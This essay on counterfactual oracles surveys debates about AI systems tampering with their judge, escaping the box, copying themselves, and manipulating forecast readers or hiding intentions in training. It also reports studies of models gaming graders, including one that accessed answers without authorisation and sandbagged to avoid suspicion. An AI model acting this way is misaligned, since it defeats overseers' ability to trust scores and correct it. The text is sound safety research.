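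### Shutdown and the next question

Trazzi also doubted that shutting an oracle down after each answer would make it care only about that answer. A sufficiently intelligent oracle would realise that a nearly identical version of itself would soon face a similar question. If it wanted that version to succeed too, it would still have a reason to escape.

Carey answered that designers get to choose the AI's value function, so they can simply make it care about the current answer alone. He considered the shutdowns and zero rewards over-engineered, and proposed a more direct method:

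1. The oracle makes random predictions, and chance decides whether anyone reads them.
2. The designers record each prediction, the resulting state of the world and the prediction's accuracy.
3. The oracle learns from these records how its predictions change the world.
4. It then chooses the prediction that would be most accurate if the world had received a blank answer.

For the company that earns 6 when nobody reads a forecast, a forecast of 6 has no error by this measure, and a forecast of 10.5 has a squared error of 20.25. The method therefore gives the same answer as erasure.

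Trazzi accepted that an oracle concerned with only one step would have no motive to escape for the sake of later versions, but he didn't see how a shutdown rule would produce one. If everything resets after each answer, the oracle has no experience of shutdown to learn from.

Carey's reply works for a program that searches for the answer that scores highest under a formula, because the program's designers write the formula. With a trained network, the designers choose only the signal that adjusts the network.

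The difference matters because people read nearly all of a counterfactual oracle's answers. Erasure stops an answer from influencing its own score, but an answer that people read can still influence the scores of later, erased answers. Suppose the chance of erasure is 1 in 100 and the company's profits have a variance of 1. One possible answer would persuade the owner to run the company more cautiously, which would reduce the variance to 0.25. If the judge scored this answer, its squared error would be 0.25 higher than an honest forecast's, so giving it raises the expected penalty by 0.0025. An oracle that cares only about the current question has no reason to accept this increase. An oracle that also cares about later questions does, because the steadier profits would reduce the expected penalty on the next question alone by about 0.0074, almost three times the increase.

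### The judge as a target

Alex Turner objected that the design relied on engineers outsmarting a superintelligence. Wei Dai answered that this seemed to describe AI safety as a whole. Turner said he wanted a proposal to explain why manipulation happens and give a principled reason to expect less of it. His example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to learn what a person wants by working with them. He didn't expect this to work in every case, but thought it addressed a real cause of conflict.

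Turner thought erasure only moves the problem of withstanding the oracle's manipulation from the reader to the automated judge and the box. If the judge is a machine that tracks share prices, the oracle might get its best score by altering the machine to match its answer. People couldn't discover this from the answer, because the design doesn't let them read it. Turner also asked why anyone assumed that shutdown would work, since the oracle needs some time to think and might use that time to copy itself elsewhere. He would have been more comfortable with an oracle that didn't want to leave its box.

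In Wei Dai's supervised version of the design, the judge is a short program that measures a distance. Turner objected in the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the oracle might tamper even with this program, and Wei Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller than with other ways of training. It probably is, because a program that subtracts two numbers offers less to exploit than one that evaluates an argument. But the paper's proof requires a judge that the oracle cannot manipulate, and a simple judge doesn't guarantee that.

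### What training selects for

Christiano thought they were asking the wrong question, because even if tampering with the judge earned a perfect score, training wouldn't necessarily produce a system that tampers. He pointed out that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, doesn't optimise for this behaviour.

Suppose an oracle forecasts a profit of 9 and the actual profit is 6. The squared error is (9 − 6)² = 9, and its slope with respect to the forecast is 2 × (9 − 6) = 6. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the network so that its forecast would have been slightly lower. This calculation treats the recorded profit as a fixed number. Even if the forecast had influenced the profit or corrupted the record, the slope would contain no term for that influence, so training wouldn't push the network to exert more of it.

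This protection is weaker if operators use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries an answer and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. If the oracle tampered successfully, training would make further tampering more likely. Even with supervised learning, an oracle that had already hacked the judge could give itself zero loss, and training would stop changing it. Christiano agreed, but said the same was true of any system that interfered with its own training or copied itself to another computer. He thought all these cases were part of the inner alignment problem.

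Inner alignment means getting a trained model to pursue the objective it was trained on rather than another that fits the same data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example, in which an AI rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. This looked like the intended behaviour as long as the coin was on the right.

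Wei Dai used Christiano's suggestion to restate Turner's objection. Training should produce a model that minimises the actual distance between its forecast and the correct answer, but it might produce one that minimises the number the judge computes. Both models behave identically in every episode without tampering, so the designers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

He then noticed that even the model he wanted could be dangerous. It could reduce the actual distance by changing the correct answer, for instance by escaping its box and forcing the company's profit to match its forecast. A safe model would have to ignore any influence it had over the outcome.

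| What the model tries to do | In an ordinary erased episode | If it could alter the judge | If it could control the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the best computed score | Forecasts honestly | Alters the judge | May control the profit |
| Match the actual profit | Forecasts honestly | Has no reason to alter it | Controls the profit |
| Match the profit as if it had no influence | Forecasts honestly | Has no reason to alter it | Has no reason to control it |

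Wei Dai called the last of these "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and asked whether training could be made to converge on it. Nobody in the discussion answered. He now thought the design depended on a harder inner alignment problem than he had expected.

### Caring about later episodes

A commenter called Ofer questioned whether an oracle that cared about later episodes would count as a failure of inner alignment. He described a training method that checks only whether the model achieved its goal in the current episode. The method leaves the model unchanged if it succeeded and replaces all its parameters with random ones if it failed.

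This procedure, if run for long enough, favours models that succeed in every future episode. For example, suppose an honest model fails one time in ten, and a manipulative model, which makes later questions easier, fails one time in a thousand. The honest model lasts 10 episodes on average and the manipulative one lasts 1,000. Even if random parameters produce honest models a hundred times as often, manipulative models will be in place half the time.

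Wei Dai replied that gradient descent seemed different. If a model accepts a larger error now to reduce its errors later, gradient updates for the current episode move it away from that behaviour. Ofer agreed that his argument did not apply to gradient descent, though he thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep and copy whatever survives. On 9 November 2019 he added a note to his original comment saying he no longer thought the argument applied to common practical learning algorithms, and credited a reader named Abram with showing him the mistake. The example is still a warning that a method can evaluate models one episode at a time and yet favour those that plan across many.

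Christiano didn't count Ofer's method as episodic, because it optimises total performance. Wei Dai said this hadn't been obvious to him until he simulated the method in his head, and asked for a general way to tell whether a method is episodic. Christiano knew of no mechanical test. He suggested asking whether taking actions that lead to high rewards in future episodes makes a model more likely to emerge from training. With Ofer's method it clearly does, since only models that take such actions last. With ordinary methods he saw no obvious mechanism for this, and he said most of them are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best performance within each episode.

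Hubinger was less reassured. He called a model non-myopic if its objective extends to later episodes, and distinguished two ways this could arise. If the training method rewards performance across episodes, the designers have chosen the wrong training objective. If it doesn't, training may still produce a non-myopic model because such models are simpler or easier to find.

Wei Dai doubted that gradient descent would stop at such a model. Some of its parameters would presumably control how far ahead it looked, and reducing that distance would improve its current forecasts, so training should keep reducing it until the model looked no further than the present question. Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning often teaches an agent to value later steps within an episode. An agent whose actions can affect the next episode might keep planning past a boundary that exists only in the training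 procedure. Wei Dai pointed out that a supervised oracle may have no later steps to value, since it gives one answer and gets one score. But he thought inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should try to solve the general problem.

His argument works only if foresight makes the oracle's forecasts worse during training. If a farsighted oracle forecasts honestly in every erased episode, gradient descent has no error to correct. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, one writer thought a capable predictor might reach this state. The writer reasoned that honest forecasting is the best it can do while it is too weak to manipulate anyone, and that once it is strong enough, it can hide its intentions during training. A critic answered that the predictor would first have to pass through a stage where it planned badly and sometimes tried to influence the world when it was actually in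 training. Gradient descent would then weaken the planning that had made its forecast worse.

Random erasure helps the critic's argument, because an oracle that can't predict which answers will be erased risks a correction whenever it gives a manipulative one. But corrections would be rare, so people would probably read many manipulative answers before the first correction.

### Tests on short-sighted learners

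Experiments support Wei Dai's view of gradient descent, but also show how easily developers can lose its protection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked simple learners to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. However, forecasting more than 0.5 for one number removes all the variation from the other on the next turn. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes later forecasts easier.

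Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never gave the worse forecast to make later ones easier. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often did give the worse forecast, although each was still learning only from its current error.

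A company that trained ten oracles and kept those with the best yearly records would be doing something similar. An oracle whose published answers made its clients more predictable would have a better record on its erased answers, so the company would be more likely to keep it, and neither erasure nor gradient descent would prevent this.

In another test, each learner played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned 0.5 more than cooperating on the current turn, but reduced the next turn's reward by 1. A learner trained only on its current reward should therefore defect. Learners using a basic method did defect, but population-based training again made many of them cooperate.

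Even without a population, Q-learning, a short-sighted method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes failed. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time. Because a learner tends to repeat its actions, most of its rewards come from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, or defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation can then look just as good as defection, even though switching to defection would immediately earn more. An oracle that learned from average rewards could make the same mistake, crediting a manipulative answer with easy questions that the oracle's earlier answers had created.

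Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. For the oracles, this would mean giving each one a different client after every question. The method reduced the behaviour to near its normal level in most of the simple tests, but didn't work well in a simulated news service where recommendations changed readers' interests.

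### Evidence from language models

Such small learners can't form beliefs about their own training, but recent language models can. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output, much like the oracle's judge.

They trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents, because a model told directly what the grader wanted might recognise a test and behave accordingly. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while the company's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, each copy had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to complete a coding task.

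They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also sided with the grader more often on average, though the size of the trend varied. In a separate test, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 points before training that taught it to cheat for reward, and by 86 points afterwards.

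These results partly support the paper's assumption. A system that pursues its score is close to the reward-maximising agent that Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind. If it cares only about the current episode, can't predict erasure and can't reach the judge, it should forecast honestly. But such a system would also attack the judge if it could, so the results strengthen Turner's objection too. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A judge that measured only accuracy could not have detected this.

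The tests provide less evidence about goals beyond the episode. Some models may value the grader's approval for its own sake, while others may seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both kinds would follow the grader's preferences in these tests and could do well in training. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training cases where that goal leads to bad scores. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail here, because a model that pursues its score will adapt to the new cases and keep scoring well.

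The o3 results also come from reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps, so they don't show that a forecaster trained on labelled outcomes would learn the same motive.

### What accurate training would leave unsolved

An oracle that cares only about its current loss could also have a dangerous motive. Ofer imagined one that tries to get people to run many copies of it, each almost certain to have a low loss, perhaps because the copies already contain the right answer. If the oracle can't tell which copy it is, creating more such copies makes it more likely to be one of them. Christiano replied that episodic training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared in training, and Ofer agreed that it was another inner alignment problem.

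Wei Dai listed further problems that don't depend on the oracle having the wrong goal. He acknowledged that they also affect other kinds of oracle, but thought they made it wrong or misleading for the paper to call both its designs safe and useful.

An oracle might conclude that it could be inside a simulation whose controllers will later change its training signal. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to such controllers recording the company's profit as 1,000. If the ordinary expected profit is 6, its best forecast is 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15.94. Erasure doesn't help, because the controllers' number would appear whether or not anyone in the company had read the forecast. In a more elaborate case, the controllers could choose a signal that makes the oracle's answer help them take over the real world. If the expected change never comes, the oracle will become less confident that it is in that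 particular simulation, but people may have acted on its answer by then.

A hostile party on the real Earth could also control the training signal. Besides an AI like the one in cousin_it's chain of messages, Wei Dai mentioned an unfriendly government, which might already exist when someone asks the question. If the oracle expects that government to falsify next year's accounts, an accurate forecast describes the false accounts. By choosing what to record, the government could influence the company's decisions a year earlier. Keeping the oracle's answer from the judge doesn't prevent this, because the falsification needn't depend on the answer.

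Wei Dai's remaining concern was that if an oracle can't predict people exactly, it may predict something similar to a person but with different values. This matters most for the contest entries that ask what researchers would write or what a committee would recommend. Suppose an oracle imitates a committee's style and technical knowledge almost perfectly, but gives slightly too little weight to the risk of an accident. Its recommendations would match the committee's on most questions, so its average error would be small. The operators could see a good score and still receive a dangerous recommendation on the few questions where the answer depended on that risk.

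## Later formal analysis, and what became of the idea

Alex Turner had asked for a principled reason to expect less manipulation from an oracle. DeepMind researchers had given one earlier in 2019 for oracles that do pursue their reward. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed how to read a system's incentives from a diagram of what affects what.

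### The arrows that erasure removes

A causal influence diagram consists of labelled shapes joined by arrows. One shape stands for the system's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, or that the system knows it when deciding. The diagram for an ordinary question-answering system has four shapes (the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward) and these arrows:

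- from the question to the answer, because the system sees the question first
- from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it
- from the question, the answer and the state of the world to the reward, which depends on whether the answer was right

Everitt, Ortega and their co-authors first delete any arrows that carry information the decision doesn't need. They then prove that a system can benefit from a change in some part of the diagram only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward. If there is such a chain, some choice of numbers will create an incentive to make that change. Here the state of the world has an arrow to the reward, and the answer has an arrow to the state of the world, so the system has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it.

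Armstrong's design alternates between two versions of this diagram. When people read the answer, the reward is always 0, so every arrow into the reward disappears. When the answer is erased, the arrow from the answer to the state of the world disappears instead. The direct arrow from the answer to the reward remains, which gives the oracle a reason to be accurate. The oracle would still earn more reward in a more predictable world, but an erased answer can't make the world more predictable.

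In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) represent the design in a single diagram with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in one copy but not in the other. Only the copy where the answer goes unread has an arrow to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

Both papers cite Armstrong's 2017 paper and endorse its rule. Their conclusions hold only if the diagram has an arrow for every influence that exists in reality. Turner's objection amounts to adding an arrow from the answer to the automated judge. If the oracle also optimizes for reward on later questions, the diagram needs a second reward, and answers that people read can affect that reward.

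*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses two diagrams in another way. The oracle learns how the world works from the first, in which people see its answers, but chooses its answer using the second, in which they always see a blank screen. The erasure happens only in the oracle's planning, so operators never have to withhold an answer. But the oracle has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, which they may never have seen. The 2021 paper also cites the original paper on counterfactual oracles for the problem that people who get a blank screen may consult a second oracle.

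### Predictors that fit the same records

The second DeepMind paper assumed that a system trained on independently produced labels would keep acting as if its answers had no effect, even after people began using them. Rubi and Johannes questioned this in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Historical records contain no cases where the system's forecast affected the outcome, so they can't determine how the system will act when its forecast does.

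Suppose an oracle trains on accounts from before it existed, for the company that earns 6 when nobody sees a forecast. Each of these predictors would fit the accounts equally well:

| What the predictor has learned to forecast | Its forecast once people consult it |
|---|---|
| Profit if nobody reads any forecast | 6 |
| Profit if people read a simple oracle that always answers 5 | 7.2 |
| Profit if people read another oracle, which forecasts 6 | 7.8 |
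| Actual profit, including the effect of its own forecast | 10.5 |

Rubi and Johannes suggested the simple oracle in the second row because people who already have an oracle feel less pressure to build another. Its fixed answers also prevent the forecasts from climbing toward 10.5. But someone has to choose those answers, and the choice affects every forecast.

They called an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores all the effects of its answer when choosing that answer. In their view, a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind. Someone who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows the fight is imaginary, but may still pick an answer that impresses their friends. An oracle could likewise predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, while choosing that answer for its effect on the people who will actually read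 it.

They would have preferred an oracle that doesn't know it exists, but thought this knowledge would be hard to remove. The oracle might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". Even an oracle with no concept of itself could make a self-confirming prediction. If it has noticed that some other system's forecasts always come true, it will look for a future in which that system's next forecast also comes true, and any such future contains a fixed point.

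Predictors can also differ in how they choose between fixed points. Suppose that an 80% forecast of some event would be correct if announced, and so would a 30% forecast. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the first forecast scores −0.50 on average and the second −0.61. An oracle that maximises its score will announce 80%, while one that has only learned to report its estimates could announce either. Rubi and Johannes thought training might favour the second kind, because both have to estimate the probabilities but only the first needs a further calculation.

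Random erasure reduces this ambiguity by providing scored cases from the period when people normally read the answers. A forecast of 10.5 does badly in those cases.

### Why an accurate forecaster exaggerates

The proof that an honest forecast scores best assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when a forecast can affect a yes-or-no outcome, proper scoring rules can reward an expert for manipulating it. The paper also gives a simple class of rules that avoids the problem within the same model.

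Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson then measured how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Suppose an expert forecasts a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and *q* is the actual probability once depositors have read the forecast. Under the quadratic score, a version of squared error, the expected score is

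q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The first two terms are larger when the outcome is more predictable, and the last is a penalty for inaccuracy. If the forecast can't affect *q*, only the penalty matters, and the expert does best by reporting honestly. If it can, the expert may accept some inaccuracy in exchange for a more predictable outcome.

For example, suppose a forecast of 70% is a fixed point, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the actual probability by a quarter of a point. Moving the forecast from 70% to 71% adds 0.0020 to the score for predictability and subtracts only 0.0001 for inaccuracy. The highest-scoring forecast is 80%, which leads to an actual probability of 72.5% and scores 0.590, against 0.580 for the fixed point.

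The paper gives an upper limit on this kind of error. For the quadratic score and two outcomes, it is

|p − q| ≤ L · |p − 0.5|,

where *L* is the most that the actual probability can change for each unit of change in the forecast. In the example, the limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is exactly the error the expert makes. For other scoring rules, the limit is *L* multiplied by the slope of the convex function behind the rule and divided by its curvature. Erasure makes *L* zero in every scored case, so the limit on the error is zero too.

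When people react more strongly, the result can be much worse. In the paper's own bank example, the actual probability is

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, the expert does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability 94.6%. This forecast scores 0.892, while the harmless fixed point at 10% scores 0.820. The expert doesn't want the bank to fail, but a bank that almost certainly will is easier to predict.

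The paper proves that if people's reaction varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad enough family, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 random reactions, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. The effect can therefore be substantial, but the simulation used artificial linear reactions, so it doesn't measure how large the effect would be in a real market.

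When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. An expert might receive millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

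The problem comes from rewarding predictability, so another approach is to score only inaccuracy. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proved that this works if the score is an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the probabilities it produces. For example, with two independent outcomes of the same forecast, the two errors can be multiplied, and their average product is (p − q)², which has no term for predictability. But a single bank provides only one outcome, so its forecast can't be scored this way. Even if it could, all three fixed points would get the same perfect score, including the one at 90%.

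### Forecasts for each possible decision

Boeken and colleagues also examined conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under each possible response. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large epidemic is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. A forecast above 50% then prevents the epidemic and a lower one allows it, so no single forecast can be right. But "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

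This removes the forecast's influence on the outcome if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. But it creates a new problem because the forecaster can influence which decision people make. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a founder will launch whichever of two products an expert says is more likely to succeed. The first has a 50% chance and the second a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic score, an honest expert earns −0.69 on average. If the expert claims that the first product has only a 20% chance, the founder launches the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expert earns −0.56. The founder can't discover the lie from the result because the first product never launches.

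Othman and Sandholm had proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single expert advises someone who always takes the best option. Hudson's solution uses at least two experts and gives each its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The founder believes the more favourable forecast for each product.

If one expert now claims 20% for the first product and the other honestly says 50%, the founder launches the first. The liar's ordinary score is −0.92 and the rival's is −0.69, so the liar's final score is the difference, −0.22. Steering the founder to the more predictable product would not have helped either, because both experts' ordinary scores would have risen equally, cancelling the gain. Hudson proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes and experts alike, only this kind of competition gives the required incentive.

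Hubinger's similar idea in the 2019 contest would have left ordinary training unchanged. Hudson's experiments avoid this difficulty because their training includes the effect of each forecast on the decision. The models forecast eight outcomes for each of eight possible actions. Without competition, they became better at predicting the chosen action but worse across all the actions, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation that models had already learned.

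The advantage of joint scoring over erasure is that people can read every forecast, and the forecasts describe the world in which they do so. But joint scoring needs a list of actions that covers every way the forecast could influence the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks about restaurants but not dishes. An expert can predict that the professor won't enjoy a certain restaurant, and so lead them to order something cheap there. A bank run is harder to handle, because thousands of depositors react to the forecast and nobody can list all their possible decisions. Erasure blocks all these reactions without anyone having to list them.

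Hudson's proofs also assume the experts have the same information. If one expert knows much more than its rival about the second product, it might again gain by steering the founder toward it. Honesty is strictly best only for the action people take, unless they sometimes choose other actions at random.

Hudson cites Armstrong's 2017 paper as the origin of concern about oracles whose predictions affect outcomes, although LessWrong readers had discussed the problem in 2012. Joint scoring doesn't use Armstrong's rule.

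### Asking a language model about another world

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so people can ask it about an imagined world by describing that world in the text. Rubi and Johannes had suggested this as another way to get a counterfactual oracle. They pursued it with Hubinger and others in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which cites *Underspecification of Oracle AI* and Wei Dai's 2019 restatement of Armstrong's design.

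One proposed test for self-fulfilling prophecies has two parts:

1. Tell the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be.
2. Ask the same question, but tell the model that they will ignore its answer.

If people will follow any suggestion, many predictions could come true. A model that favours simple experiments when told that people will follow its suggestions, but not when told that people will ignore them, is probably using its influence to make its task easier. Telling the model that people will ignore it resembles erasure, but Armstrong's operators actually hide some answers, while this model only has a statement that it may not believe.

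In a later forum discussion, one participant argued that none of this was needed if developers were careful about which results they used for training. If nobody sees a prediction until after it has been used for training, training can't reward the prediction for making itself come true. The participant recognised this as the central idea of counterfactual oracles.

The reply was that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that such prophecies exist, even if none appeared in its training data. It might hypothesize that a hostile AI had taken over and filled the solar system with copies of whatever text would turn the model hostile. That text would then be the most likely continuation, so the model would produce it and become hostile. The first participant found this far-fetched and said they would gladly trade their worries about AI agents for worries like this. The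 scenario depends on several unlikely steps, but it has the same structure as cousin_it's message from the future, where keeping answers out of the training data wasn't enough either.

### The Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal for a safe predictor is the Scientist AI, a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio. According to Heitzig, the programme's earlier work took an approach close to Armstrong's. In 2024, Bengio and others suggested asking only counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if the answer were deleted. This puts the erasure into the wording of the question, so nobody has to delete the answer.

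*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, using a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true from a fixed collection of records. The predictor treats a recorded measurement or proof as a fact, but treats something a person wrote only as evidence that the person wrote it. It should therefore learn to explain what people say instead of imitating it.

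The central requirement is that nothing the predictor causes once it is in use may affect its training. Developers can't reward it for the effects of its answers, or test several versions in use and keep the one with the best results. That kind of selection produced manipulation in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The mathematical model assumes that the predictor's published answers caused none of the records it trains on.

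Armstrong's proof requires a similar condition, which erasure meets by hiding the answer. The Scientist AI meets it by closing the records before the predictor answers anyone. No answers have to be withheld, but the records soon go out of date. Developers can add the results of published forecasts when they train a successor, which then has to learn how those forecasts changed events. Armstrong's sequence predictor similarly had to learn what its erasure mark meant.

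Bengio and colleagues say they took inspiration from a 2017 paper by Babcock and others on counterfactual disconnection. They cite the 2012 article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They instead want to train one that never develops preferences, and they don't use random erasure.

Their system also handles self-confirming predictions differently. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each possible forecast. A separate program, written in ordinary code that people can inspect, then chooses which forecast to publish. It can choose the fixed point with the lowest predicted harm if there are several, or the forecast that comes closest to being correct if there are none.

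The bank example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the chance of a run would be 40% if nobody saw a forecast:

| Method | Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the quadratic score | 100% | 94.6% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 35.5% |
| Start at 40% and repeatedly update to match the result | 10% | 10% |
| Scientist AI, choosing the least harmful fixed point | 10% | 10% |
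| Heitzig's range | 10% to 40% | Within the range, if people act on any number in it |

The third method does well here only because it starts below 60%. If it started at 65%, it would end at 90%. The Scientist AI avoids this dependence on the starting point, but somebody has to define harm and decide how to weigh it. Heitzig proposes his range as a rule that leaves nothing to choose at this step. He acknowledges that it doesn't quite fit, because the program has to publish one answer and his rule gives a set.

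The safety argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that this chance is at most

C × R,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a million and *C* is 10, the chance is at most 1 in 100,000. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards those errors. These are reasons rather than measurements, and the conclusion is only as strong as they are.

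The argument also leaves out some difficulties that affect the counterfactual oracle. It covers a single predictor, so it doesn't settle what happens when several predictors respond to one another's forecasts, and it doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers. The paper also specifies what the system for sorting facts from claims must do, but doesn't give a finished method for doing it.

Researchers still refer to Armstrong's design, often through Wei Dai's restatement. A comment on Wei Dai's page of short posts linked to that restatement on 14 February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of random erasure on a large language model, and the main experiment on a trained network is apparently still Armstrong's small one from 2017.
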